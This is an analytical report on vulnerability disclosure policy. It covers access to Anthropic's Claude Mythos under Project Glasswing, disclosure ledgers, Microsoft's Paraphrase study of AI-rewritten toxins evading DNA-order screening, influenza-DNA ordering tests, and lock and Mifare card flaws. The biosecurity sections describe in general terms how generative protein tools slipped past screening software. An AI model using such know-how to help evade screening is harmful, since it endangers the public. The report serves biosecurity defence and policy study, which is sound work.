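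A company that sells worldwide also has to choose which governments to tell. Manion noted that vendors cite fairness as a reason for telling none, since governments are both their customers and their regulators. He suggested telling those that the vendor trusts to keep the information secret and use it only for defence. That is reasonable in principle, but a vendor will find it hard to check how a government uses the information.

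According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to tell the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. By then at least one attacker knows about the flaw, so keeping it private has already partly failed. The authorities could still misuse the flaw or let it leak to others, but if they hear of attacks quickly, they can warn the likely next victims.

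China's rule goes much further. Since September 2021, it has required makers of network products in China to report any vulnerability in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also forbids finders to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw that no attacker knows, often before a patch exists. That gives state hackers an opportunity to use the flaw, though outsiders would struggle to prove in any one case that they had. Williams had to infer that Beijing was listening in 2017, but a Chinese manufacturer that receives such a warning today may have a legal duty to pass it on.

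Governments also sometimes complain of late notice about incidents in their own systems. OpenAI, for example, was late in telling Australia about its access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This notice was a breach notification, so the reasons for keeping a vulnerability private do not excuse the delay. Australia needed to know so that it could check what had happened and protect anyone affected, and waiting for a patch would not have helped with either.

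### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a decision similar to Intel's over Meltdown, but instead of choosing whom to tell about a few flaws, it had to choose who could use a model that finds them by the thousand. It judged the model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The eleven partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for all participants' use of the model.

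Early access is like a private period for flaws that nobody has found yet. The partners can search their own code before attackers have an equally good tool. But Anthropic doesn't control when this period ends. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

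At first the partners had to keep what they found confidential. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes a company spokesperson who said the partners had asked for this because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Confidentiality was a sensible request for findings about a partner's own systems, but the same terms could do harm when a finding concerned someone else's. If a large bank found a weakness in a server configuration that hundreds of smaller banks also used, a confidentiality clause might stop it from warning them.

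Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that the restrictions left smaller organisations exposed. On 18 May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic announced a change the same day, although it had begun telling partners about it the week before. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public. They must follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which in most cases still means telling the owner first.

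The new terms permit sharing but do not require it. A partner that finds a weakness common to its industry can still fix its own systems without telling anyone else, and it may have a commercial reason to keep quiet. It is also unclear from the spokesperson's account how often the old terms had prevented a warning.

Banks and their regulators were particularly interested in the findings. Quartz reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives to discuss the risks, and that findings were also reaching community and regional banks that had no access to the model. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from many countries, at the request of Andrew Bailey, governor of the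 Bank of England.

A central bank cannot patch a commercial bank's software, so it has a weaker claim to early warning than a manufacturer does. But it may be the only party that knows how many banks rely on the same supplier. It will want a plan in case a flaw in that supplier's product forces them all to take their payment systems offline on the same night. To make one, it needs the product's name, the likely patch date and some idea of the severity. It does not need the vulnerable line of code or the exploit, and leaving these out removes most of the harm that a leak from the central bank could do.

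### The argument over who goes first

The fairness objection to Glasswing is that Anthropic protected a few large firms first. Everyone else will face the same attacks once similar models spread, but with less preparation. The chosen firms may also gain customers by being safer than their rivals. *Policy Pulse* cites an argument on the website ProMarket that the programme might break American antitrust law by excluding non-members and having members share information.

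The usual argument against including more organisations is that each one adds employees who could steal or misuse the model and computers through which an intruder could reach it. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre publicly called the limited release responsible. The argument is stronger for Mythos than it was for Meltdown, because a leaked warning exposes one group of flaws, while an attacker with access to the model could keep finding new ones.

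How much outsiders lose also depends on who maintains their software. When Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows, users outside Glasswing get the patch at the same time as everyone else. An organisation loses more if it depends on software that no partner maintains, such as a control system from a small specialist firm or a program its own staff wrote. The fairness objection is therefore most convincing for utilities, hospitals and small suppliers, and less convincing for a company that mainly wants to keep up with a competitor.

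Anthropic's later choices partly addressed this concern. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and estimated that, for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before getting access. A threshold of 100 million people favours suppliers of widely used software, which makes sense if their patches protect their customers, but it does little for a town's water company with unusual equipment.

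The Aspen Digital essay that proposed public rules for early access lists three dangers in letting developers choose recipients privately. A developer can't know every kind of equipment that critical industries use, so it will miss some. Organisations left out cannot tell whether the reason was risk or personal connections. And if developers release powerful tools faster than defenders can absorb them, repairs may slow down.

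The proposed public framework would set out who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order access expands, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the rules. Eligibility would depend on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, or on whether its technology is likely to yield important findings. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share lessons promptly, which goes further than the permission Anthropic gave its partners in May. The proposal would not create a new licensing regime, and existing US advisory bodies and industry councils could coordinate the framework.

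The authors' employer, Comcast, would have a strong case for access under these criteria. One of the four has also led a working group for the national telecommunications advisory committee that they name as a possible coordinator, and holds posts in the communications industry's council. Public criteria can still be worthwhile, since a small hospital would benefit from knowing the rules at least as much as Comcast would. But criteria based on the consequences of failure will tend to put large companies first, and the essay says little about how a small organisation could make its case. The criteria should also include what an applicant could do with early access that nobody else could do for it.

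Anthropic has moved some way towards this. It said in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, and since October 2026 security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that its most capable model for security work is still available only to vetted organisations. The company's decisions about access are not always final. Earlier in the year a US export-control directive suspended all access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. Public criteria from an American advisory committee might therefore do little to reassure organisations outside the US, such as a bank in Frankfurt.

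### Telling the public that a flaw exists

Most people will never be on a list for early warning, but a finder can still tell them that a flaw exists without telling them how to exploit it. Project Zero has done this since 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the owner's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. For example, one entry lists a flaw in Samsung's image codecs, which decode picture files, reported on 28 October 2026 with a deadline of 26 January 2027.

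Willis explained that the notices are mainly for manufacturers further down the supply chain. When a company that designs graphics chips fixes its driver, the fix protects nobody until phone makers build it into their own updates and users install them. He called the delay before phone makers include the fix the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the notice can ask its supplier about the fix and set aside engineers to test it, while an ordinary user can do little except install the update when it comes.

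The results so far are hard to judge. Willis had hoped to show how long fixes take to reach users after the first report. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 57 flaws reported that year that their owners had dealt with, but for 46 of them the date on which a fix first protected a user's device was "Unknown".

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice without an indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also cautioned that Google is not a neutral finder, because it gains when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. On the November list, 33 of the 44 open reports concerned Apple, which may only reflect where the team had been looking. But Google also reported flaws in its own Android and Pixel products, which accounted for five of the six flaws still unfixed after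 their deadlines.

A more serious problem is that even a bare notice helps attackers decide where to search. The list includes 14 reports about Apple's image codecs from a single day in August. Willis promised to withhold anything that the team believed would materially help someone find a flaw, and in 2025 a product name probably gave away little. Cheap AI models can now find many known flaws when given the right files. A notice does not name the files, but 14 reports about one component are a strong hint. The team could reduce the risk by naming a broader product group, but that would make it harder for a phone maker to tell whether the notice concerned it.

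Anthropic's ledger reveals much less. For each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash of the details, a string of characters computed from the text by a standard method called SHA-3-512. Anyone who applies the method to the same text gets the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, detailed report from its hash, or to write a second report with the same hash.

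Publishing the hash commits Anthropic to a text that it hasn't yet shown anyone outside the company. Suppose it lists a hash in November and releases the details in February. A reader can then check whether the hash of the February text matches the November entry. If it does, Anthropic had that exact text when the entry appeared, and has not since made the flaw sound worse or added a discovery that someone else made in January.

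A match proves nothing else. It doesn't show that the flaw exists, since a false report has a hash too, or that Anthropic found the flaw first, told the maintainer promptly or rated the severity correctly. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Independent proof of the date requires a copy of the ledger that an outsider saved at the time.

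Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the entry shows only the hash and the commitment date. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows the discovery date and the severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the private period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a mark, so the company can't hide a mistake by deleting the entry.

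Publishing a hash lets critics such as Schneier, who objected that Anthropic was withholding the details, check the company's claims later. A system administrator cannot act on it, because she cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is in her mail server or in a program she has never used. With Project Zero's notice, she would at least know which product to watch, but so would attackers.

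## Gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can order it by entering its sequence on a company's website. Before making the DNA, responsible companies use software to check the order for parts of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers discovered that AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that this software failed to recognise it. They treated the discovery like a software flaw, so the case is a good test of whether CVD works outside computing.

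### How companies check an order

DNA carries the instructions for building proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of small molecule called amino acids. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and the resulting shape largely determines what the protein does. The poison ricin is a protein, so a company that sells the gene for ricin is selling part of the means to make it.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two kinds of check. Sequence screening compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. Legitimacy screening checks whether the customer has a good reason to want a flagged sequence. Both are necessary because matches are often harmless, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need DNA from dangerous organisms.

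Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that after the anthrax letters of 2001, a firm called Blue Heron tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of government-listed pathogens. In 2009 five companies founded what became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to have a human expert review every match and then accept the order, investigate the customer further, or refuse. The consortium now has more than 40 members in ten countries, which together hold most of the world market.

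Some companies, including Twist Bioscience, have built their own screening systems. Others can use a program from a specialist such as RTX BBN, the research arm of a defence contractor. Free options include SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and an open-source program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit launched in 2024. SecureDNA compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so that customers' designs stay secret and nobody can mine the database for dangerous sequences.

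These programs do not all screen for the same things. Governments publish lists of regulated organisms and toxins, but the lists don't specify which stretches of DNA make them dangerous. An industry group has been working on a shared list of sequences, but by June 2026 it had issued no standards or test sets. Epstein and colleagues also cite interviews with 18 companies, which showed that screening sensitivity varied between companies.

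A gap in screening matters because a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, pointed out in a Microsoft Research podcast that computer security has no equally clear point at which to stop an attack. But screening is one barrier among several, since a person who gets a dangerous gene past the software still needs the skill to use it. There are also other ways to obtain a pathogen.

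### What the Paraphrase Project found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop he was preparing on AI and biosecurity. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, whether freely available AI tools could alter a toxin's amino acid sequence so that the screening software would miss it. They later named the project Paraphrase. Like a sentence reworded without changing its meaning, a paraphrased protein has different amino acids but should fold into much the same shape.

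Researchers generated thousands of variants of ricin on a computer and asked DNA companies to run them through their screening software, and almost all passed. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two companies, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), while The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports four.

The software failed because it identified danger mainly by similarity to known sequences. The industry had faced a milder version of this problem before. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and when biologists began choosing sequences that suited the cells they were working with, programs that compared only DNA had trouble recognising familiar genes. Companies that were not already comparing proteins as well had to start. Paraphrasing also changes the protein's sequence, which makes that comparison less reliable.

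A repair that recognised only rewritten ricin would have been of limited use, so the team chose 72 proteins: 62 toxins that are under export control or otherwise worrying, and ten viral proteins. It generated more than 70,000 variants of them and used a computer to predict each one's shape. The team then scored the variants on how closely the predicted shape resembled the original and how much confidence the prediction deserved. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for the screening software to catch.

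Before the repair, results differed widely between programs, and some flagged hardly any of those high-scoring variants. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repaired programs did far better. According to GlobalSpec, they caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. That figure covers several programs together, so a particular company's protection may be better or worse.

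The study does not show that any of these variants would poison anyone, because nobody made the proteins in a laboratory for it. Wittmann himself calls the link between shape and function a first approximation. A protein can keep its shape but lose its effect, so the remaining 3% may include many harmless designs.

This uncertainty is hard to remove. Someone who finds a software flaw can prove it with a working exploit. The equivalent proof for a gap in screening would be a working toxin that the screening software does not detect, and making one would create the danger the project was meant to prevent. People who report these gaps will often have to ask for repairs without showing how much harm the gaps could do.

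The repair will also work for only a limited time. The variants were all versions of known toxins, and the improved software looks for proteins that roughly resemble natural ones. Alexanian thinks "the clock is ticking down" on that approach, because AI tools are getting better at designing proteins for a chosen function without a natural protein as a model. To catch such proteins, screening software would have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, which is much harder. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre also called predicting future dangerous proteins a significant challenge, and added that somebody might create one by accident.

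### Who was told, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist and IDT test the ricin variants; Horvitz and Wittmann finish an internal report, dated 27 October, and share it with a few trusted people, some in government |
| Within about two weeks of the discovery | Makers of the main screening programs have a first repair |
| About July 2024 | All IGSC members hear of the flaw and where to get the repaired software |
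| December 2024 | A preprint makes the work public but leaves out sensitive details |
| 2 October 2025 | The journal *Science* publishes a fuller account |

*The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, gives the date of the report. At the workshop that month, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, advised the researchers against distributing the report. One of the first readers, possibly McKelvey, called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

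Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response modelled on the emergency teams that coordinate software fixes. The response brought together makers of screening software, DNA companies and biosecurity specialists. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be worth including.

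This disclosure appears to have been handled better than Meltdown's. The people who had to write the repair worked together from the start, and the finders told the government long before the news was public. Wittmann says it took a week or two to repair all the major screening platforms. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes ten months of confidential work on tests and repairs. Both accounts can be true if the quick repair dealt with ricin and the team spent the following months extending it to the other proteins.

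Most IGSC members waited about nine months to hear about the gap, three times as long as the usual software deadline. Telling 40 competing companies in ten countries earlier would have spread news of the gap before there was a general repair for it. Companies that used one of the repaired programs were also getting protection without knowing why. But a company outside the group that relied on its own software had no such protection, and a warning would at least have let it look harder at customers who ordered unfamiliar proteins. James Diggans, vice president at Twist and chair of the IGSC's board, says members were grateful when they heard, but he was one of the people who had kept the secret from them, so his account is not the best evidence of their reaction.

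Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first repair. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave the team conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others thought the details would help people who meant harm. The team leaned towards caution in its December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. When it submitted its paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld.

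Alexanian saw a benefit in publishing more detail. Scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told her that they had read several papers about AI and biosecurity with hardly any data, and that they found this one more convincing because it had some. The version in *Science* included much of what the preprint had left out.

### Data that stay restricted

Details of a software flaw are of little use to attackers once most users have installed the patch. The Paraphrase data may remain useful to people seeking to cause harm, because the repaired screening software still misses some variants, and some companies may not have the repair or may not screen orders at all. Security writers call this an information hazard, the risk created when true information reaches people who could do harm with it.

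The authors asked of each item how much it would help a malicious person who could already download the same AI tools. They judged that much of their material would make no difference and published it. They sorted the rest into three tiers:

- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of whether the software had flagged each one;
- the code that produced them.

A list of sequences with their screening results is more dangerous than a list without them because it shows which designs the software missed. Without the results, a malicious customer would have to guess which designs would pass, and each wrong guess would risk drawing attention.

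IBBIS holds this material. Researchers request it by giving their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should get access. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply to them. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

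Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed restricted access of this kind. It is a sensible alternative to publishing everything or nothing, and it gives scientists who doubt the 97% figure a way to check it.

The arrangement offers limited protection, however. Withholding the code does little to hinder an expert if she could repeat the experiment in a few hours. It mainly slows people with less skill, who would also have the most trouble turning a sequence into a weapon. The parties are also not fully independent of each other. Alexanian is an author of the paper and works for the organisation that guards the data, Microsoft paid for the system, and other authors work for companies that make or use the screening software. Critics have to ask people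 in this group for the material they need. So far the main safeguard against bias is the written reasons for refusal, which help only if rejected applicants can discuss them publicly.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The project fairly easily met one of the six conditions for warning the owner first, which is that the owner can be identified. A few groups write the main screening programs, and Horvitz could telephone the heads of the largest DNA companies. The first repair came well within the 90 days that software owners have usually had. The public lost little by waiting, since people can't do much to protect themselves from disguised toxin orders even if they know about them.

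It was less certain that the flaw was secret. The design tools were free, and nobody knows whether someone else had tried the same thing before Microsoft, though Diggans said he was glad that the company "got here first". A disguised order that passed the software would have looked like an ordinary sale. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years, and any that also store the sequences could check them for such orders with the repaired software.

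The greatest difficulty is getting the patches to every company that needs them. Microsoft says that companies around the world have adopted them, but there is no public count of how many, and no one had the authority to make a provider install them. A patch also does nothing at a company that doesn't screen orders. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported that no country legally required screening as of mid-2024.

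Companies have a financial reason not to screen, because screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, calls the current system "largely an honor system" and warns that providers who skip the checks may win the business (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). The cost of screening is hard to reduce because an expert has to review the matches, even as the price of DNA keeps falling.

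A software vendor that leaves a flaw open exposes its own customers, who can complain or leave, whereas the victims of a toxin or a pandemic would probably never have heard of the company that sold the DNA. In the terms of Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the DNA provider bears almost none of the loss, so it will do too little unless it has another incentive. Fear of scandal provides some incentive. Epstein and colleagues write that everyone in the industry knows a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would hurt sales. But a scandal would hurt the careful companies along with the careless one.

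Publicity, the usual remedy in CVD, is riskier here. Project Zero can name a product with an unpatched flaw, and its users can switch it off, but a researcher who names a DNA company that does not screen shows malicious buyers where to order. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want policies and disclosures to leave such buyers uncertain about which providers might let an order through. They also set two targets for 2030: more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

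If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, 72% of all providers would catch a dangerous order. A buyer who didn't know which companies failed and picked one at random would have a 28% chance of success and a 72% chance of attracting an investigation. A buyer who did know would face hardly any risk, so publishing the companies' names would undo most of the benefit of meeting both targets.

### The 1918 influenza orders

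Journalists and researchers have publicly tested DNA synthesis companies. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company and the address of a London house to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome, which scientists had helped him choose to minimize the hazard. His story showed that many companies did not screen orders, or did so only sometimes, and it led to calls for regulation.

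In May 2024, according to Epstein and colleagues, three researchers, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, ran a much larger test. They sent 38 providers disguised orders for DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. That virus is on the US government's list of controlled pathogens, and an undisguised order for its genome should set off an alarm under existing procedures. Of the 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply the DNA. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

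The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a fair point about the 36, because selling to a well-known laboratory with a plausible reason to study influenza doesn't show that a company would sell the same DNA to a stranger. A better test of the whole system would have used a customer without such credentials, though that would have been harder to do legally and safely.

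The objection offers limited reassurance, because a customer's reputation can justify a sale only if the company first notices that the order needs justifying. If the disguise worked, the laboratory's reputation may have played no part in the decision. If the members did follow their procedures correctly, those procedures let the orders through, so better compliance alone would not close the gap. Esvelt also has an interest in the subject because he started the foundation behind SecureDNA, one of the screening programs that a worried company might adopt.

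The researchers released this result very differently from the Paraphrase team. Esvelt wrote an opinion article in the medical news site STAT on 8 May 2024, and a report went online. The IGSC replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next month. A peer-reviewed version of the report followed in 2026. The public therefore learned, while the weakness was still open, that nearly every company had failed, which is close to full disclosure that it existed.

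The researchers did it this way because they wanted a change in the law, and legislators do not usually act on a problem that they have to keep secret. The Paraphrase team could keep quiet because a dozen specialists were able to repair the software. Still, a count of failures can put pressure on lawmakers without a description of the disguise or the names of the companies, so a finder in this position can tell the providers and the authorities everything and give the public only the count.

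### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States now has a partly binding rule, after earlier attempts that were voluntary or revoked. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and widened it in 2023. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that declared that they screened orders, but an executive order revoked it in May 2025 and required a replacement by August. The replacement still did not exist in June 2026, and Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were confused about which guidance applied to them.

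The new U.S. policy on DNA screening came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software and the suppliers' checks by trying to defeat them. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

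This certification system supplies much of what the Paraphrase team lacked. The old framework relied on companies' own word. Under certification, if somebody finds another gap, NIST can decide whether a program still deserves its certificate, and a supplier that doesn't keep up risks losing its government-funded customers. Certification also avoids the trouble with naming and shaming, because it rewards the companies that pass without publicizing how the others failed.

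The rule does not cover companies that serve only private customers. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would extend the checks to everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

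Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate version, introduced by Tom Cotton in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). By 12 November, neither bill had become law. Large US synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market, which is unsurprising because it would impose their screening costs on cheaper rivals. Making all providers bear those costs is also a good reason for the legislation.

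In October 2024, the UK published guidance for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA there. Under it, providers should verify every customer, and customers should declare when an order contains a sequence of concern, but it is not a statute. The most ambitious plan is the EU's proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025, which would make screening a legal duty regardless of who pays for the DNA. Legislators were still considering it in June 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread abroad anyway, because foreign companies that want American customers will have to comply. That would help with large exporters, but not with small companies that sell only in their own countries.

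Screening also lacks regular tests. Diggans wants a study like Paraphrase every six months, because the design tools Paraphrase used were already two years old when *Science* published the results. Several of the same specialists have kept working on detection. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to assess short sequences but does not test how providers perform. NIST's planned tests could measure this from 2027 if Congress funds them. The agency would then have to decide how much of each result to publish while some providers are still failing.

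## Flaws the owner can reduce but not remove

The makers of the main DNA screening programs had a first fix within about two weeks. Some owners have no full fix and can only make an attack harder or limit the damage until somebody replaces the product. AI developers are often in this position when a researcher finds a way to misuse their models. Door locks and transit cards had the same problem long enough ago that we can see what publication achieved.

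### Master keys

In an office with master-keyed locks, each employee's key opens one door and the caretaker's master key opens them all. In *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (2003), Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, used methods from codebreaking to show that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock can work out the master key. The method takes little skill and leaves no evidence.

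Lock makers could not send out a patch. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), a notice for the public, Blaze wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Building owners who wanted to keep them could still limit the damage by dividing the doors into separate systems, each with its own master key. If 500 doors share one master key, a dishonest employee can get into all of them, but with ten systems of 50 doors each, he can get into only 50. A few lock designs resisted the attack but were not in wide use.

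Blaze finished the research in autumn 2002 and first circulated the details privately among people in the lock trade, law enforcement and security. He went public in January 2003 because there were signs that the details had reached the underground, and he thought a general warning would now do more good than harm.

In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recalls that most of the angry locksmiths who wrote to him complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003), Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, said the techniques were more than 100 years old and known to every locksmith who had taken the trade association's course on master keys. If so, the trade learned nothing new from the private warning. People had told Blaze that the industry had known about the method for over half a century without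 warning its customers.

The trade kept quiet about the flaw because the prevailing opinion in physical security, according to Sassaman (2003) in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Some customers don't need an expensive lock, but a customer who has never heard of the flaw can't decide whether she is one of them. Blaze thought this ignorance was why the better designs had sold badly, though their price may also have contributed.

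Publishing a flaw in a lock helps a student in a dormitory much less than a firm that owns its building, because the firm can replace its locks while the student can only ask the management to do it.

### The Mifare Classic card

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP, which had sold around a billion of them by 2008. Passengers used the cards on public transport in the Netherlands, London and Hong Kong, and employees used them to open doors. The card's security relied partly on a secret encryption method. In December 2007, the German researchers Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had reconstructed the method, but withheld some of the details. On 7 March 2008, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, copied a working access card.

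Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) lists whom the group told that week. The later dates come from another Radboud press release and a factsheet by the Dutch government's computer emergency team.

| Date in 2008 | Who was told | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | The Dutch government | Tighten security at sensitive buildings |
| 9 March | NXP | Advise customers and plan better cards |
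| 10 March | Trans Link Systems, which ran the Dutch transport card project | Work out the effect on ticketing |
| 12 March | Parliament and the public, without full details | Add other checks at doors |
| June | NXP, which received the full scientific paper in confidence | Take legal advice |
| 6 October | Everyone, with full details | Study the flaw, or exploit it |

NXP, the manufacturer, learned of the flaw two days after the government, which is unusual in CVD. But the usual reason for telling the owner first did not apply, because NXP could not end the danger. It knew of no technical countermeasure and could not alter cards already in use. The government, however, was able to strengthen the checks at its own buildings that weekend.

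NXP wanted the details withheld until 2010. According to Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, the university offered to let an arbitrator set the publication date, but NXP declined. NXP then asked a court in Arnhem to ban publication, and the judge imposed a temporary gag order while he considered the case. Computable's *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reports that the order lapsed with the ruling. NXP director Fred Rausch said the company wanted time for extra security measures to prevent large-scale cloning of the chip (DutchNews.nl, *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008).

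On 18 July the judge refused the ban. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) summarises his reasoning. A ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits restrictions only when a pressing social need has been convincingly demonstrated. The public had a strong interest in knowing about the card's defects, partly so that people could take precautions. The judge attributed any damage to the defective chip, for which NXP was responsible. He found that the university had acted with due care. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) had stressed that it told NXP and the government immediately and then withheld the details for months.

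The ruling settled who was responsible for the flaw, but publication did make attacks easier. *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen* (2011), a factsheet from the government team GOVCERT.NL, dates the first ready-made cracking software to 23 October 2008, 17 days after the paper came out. Still, NXP's plan depended on the encryption staying secret for another two years, and two teams had already reconstructed it by different methods, though the Nijmegen group built on the German researchers' results. Intelligence services or criminals may have reconstructed it too.

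### What publication achieved

Publication prompted organisations to add protection quickly, but they were slower to replace the cards. GOVCERT.NL advised them to have guards check the photographs on passes, to require a PIN for the most critical rooms and to cancel the cards of people who had left. By December 2008 Radboud University Nijmegen had also released a paper on countermeasures for systems already in use. These measures did not repair the card, but someone with a copied card might now also need a PIN or have to pass a photograph check.

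NXP had warned that replacement would take some customers months and others years. Switching early did not always protect them, because researchers broke one of the successor cards in 2011. The Dutch transport system moved to a new version of the Mifare Classic with the same weak encryption. By early 2014 it was blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and the Nijmegen researchers judged that there was much less fraud than with the old paper tickets, which were not checked at gates.

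Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* found that the cards were still widely used and still vulnerable sixteen years after their flaws were first published. *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors*, a post by his employer, Quarkslab, reports that many hotels in the United States, Europe and India use compatible cards, and calls the card's protocol "intrinsically broken". More secure cards are on sale, and disclosure gave those hotels a reason to switch, but guests bear much of the risk and probably don't know what kind of card they have.

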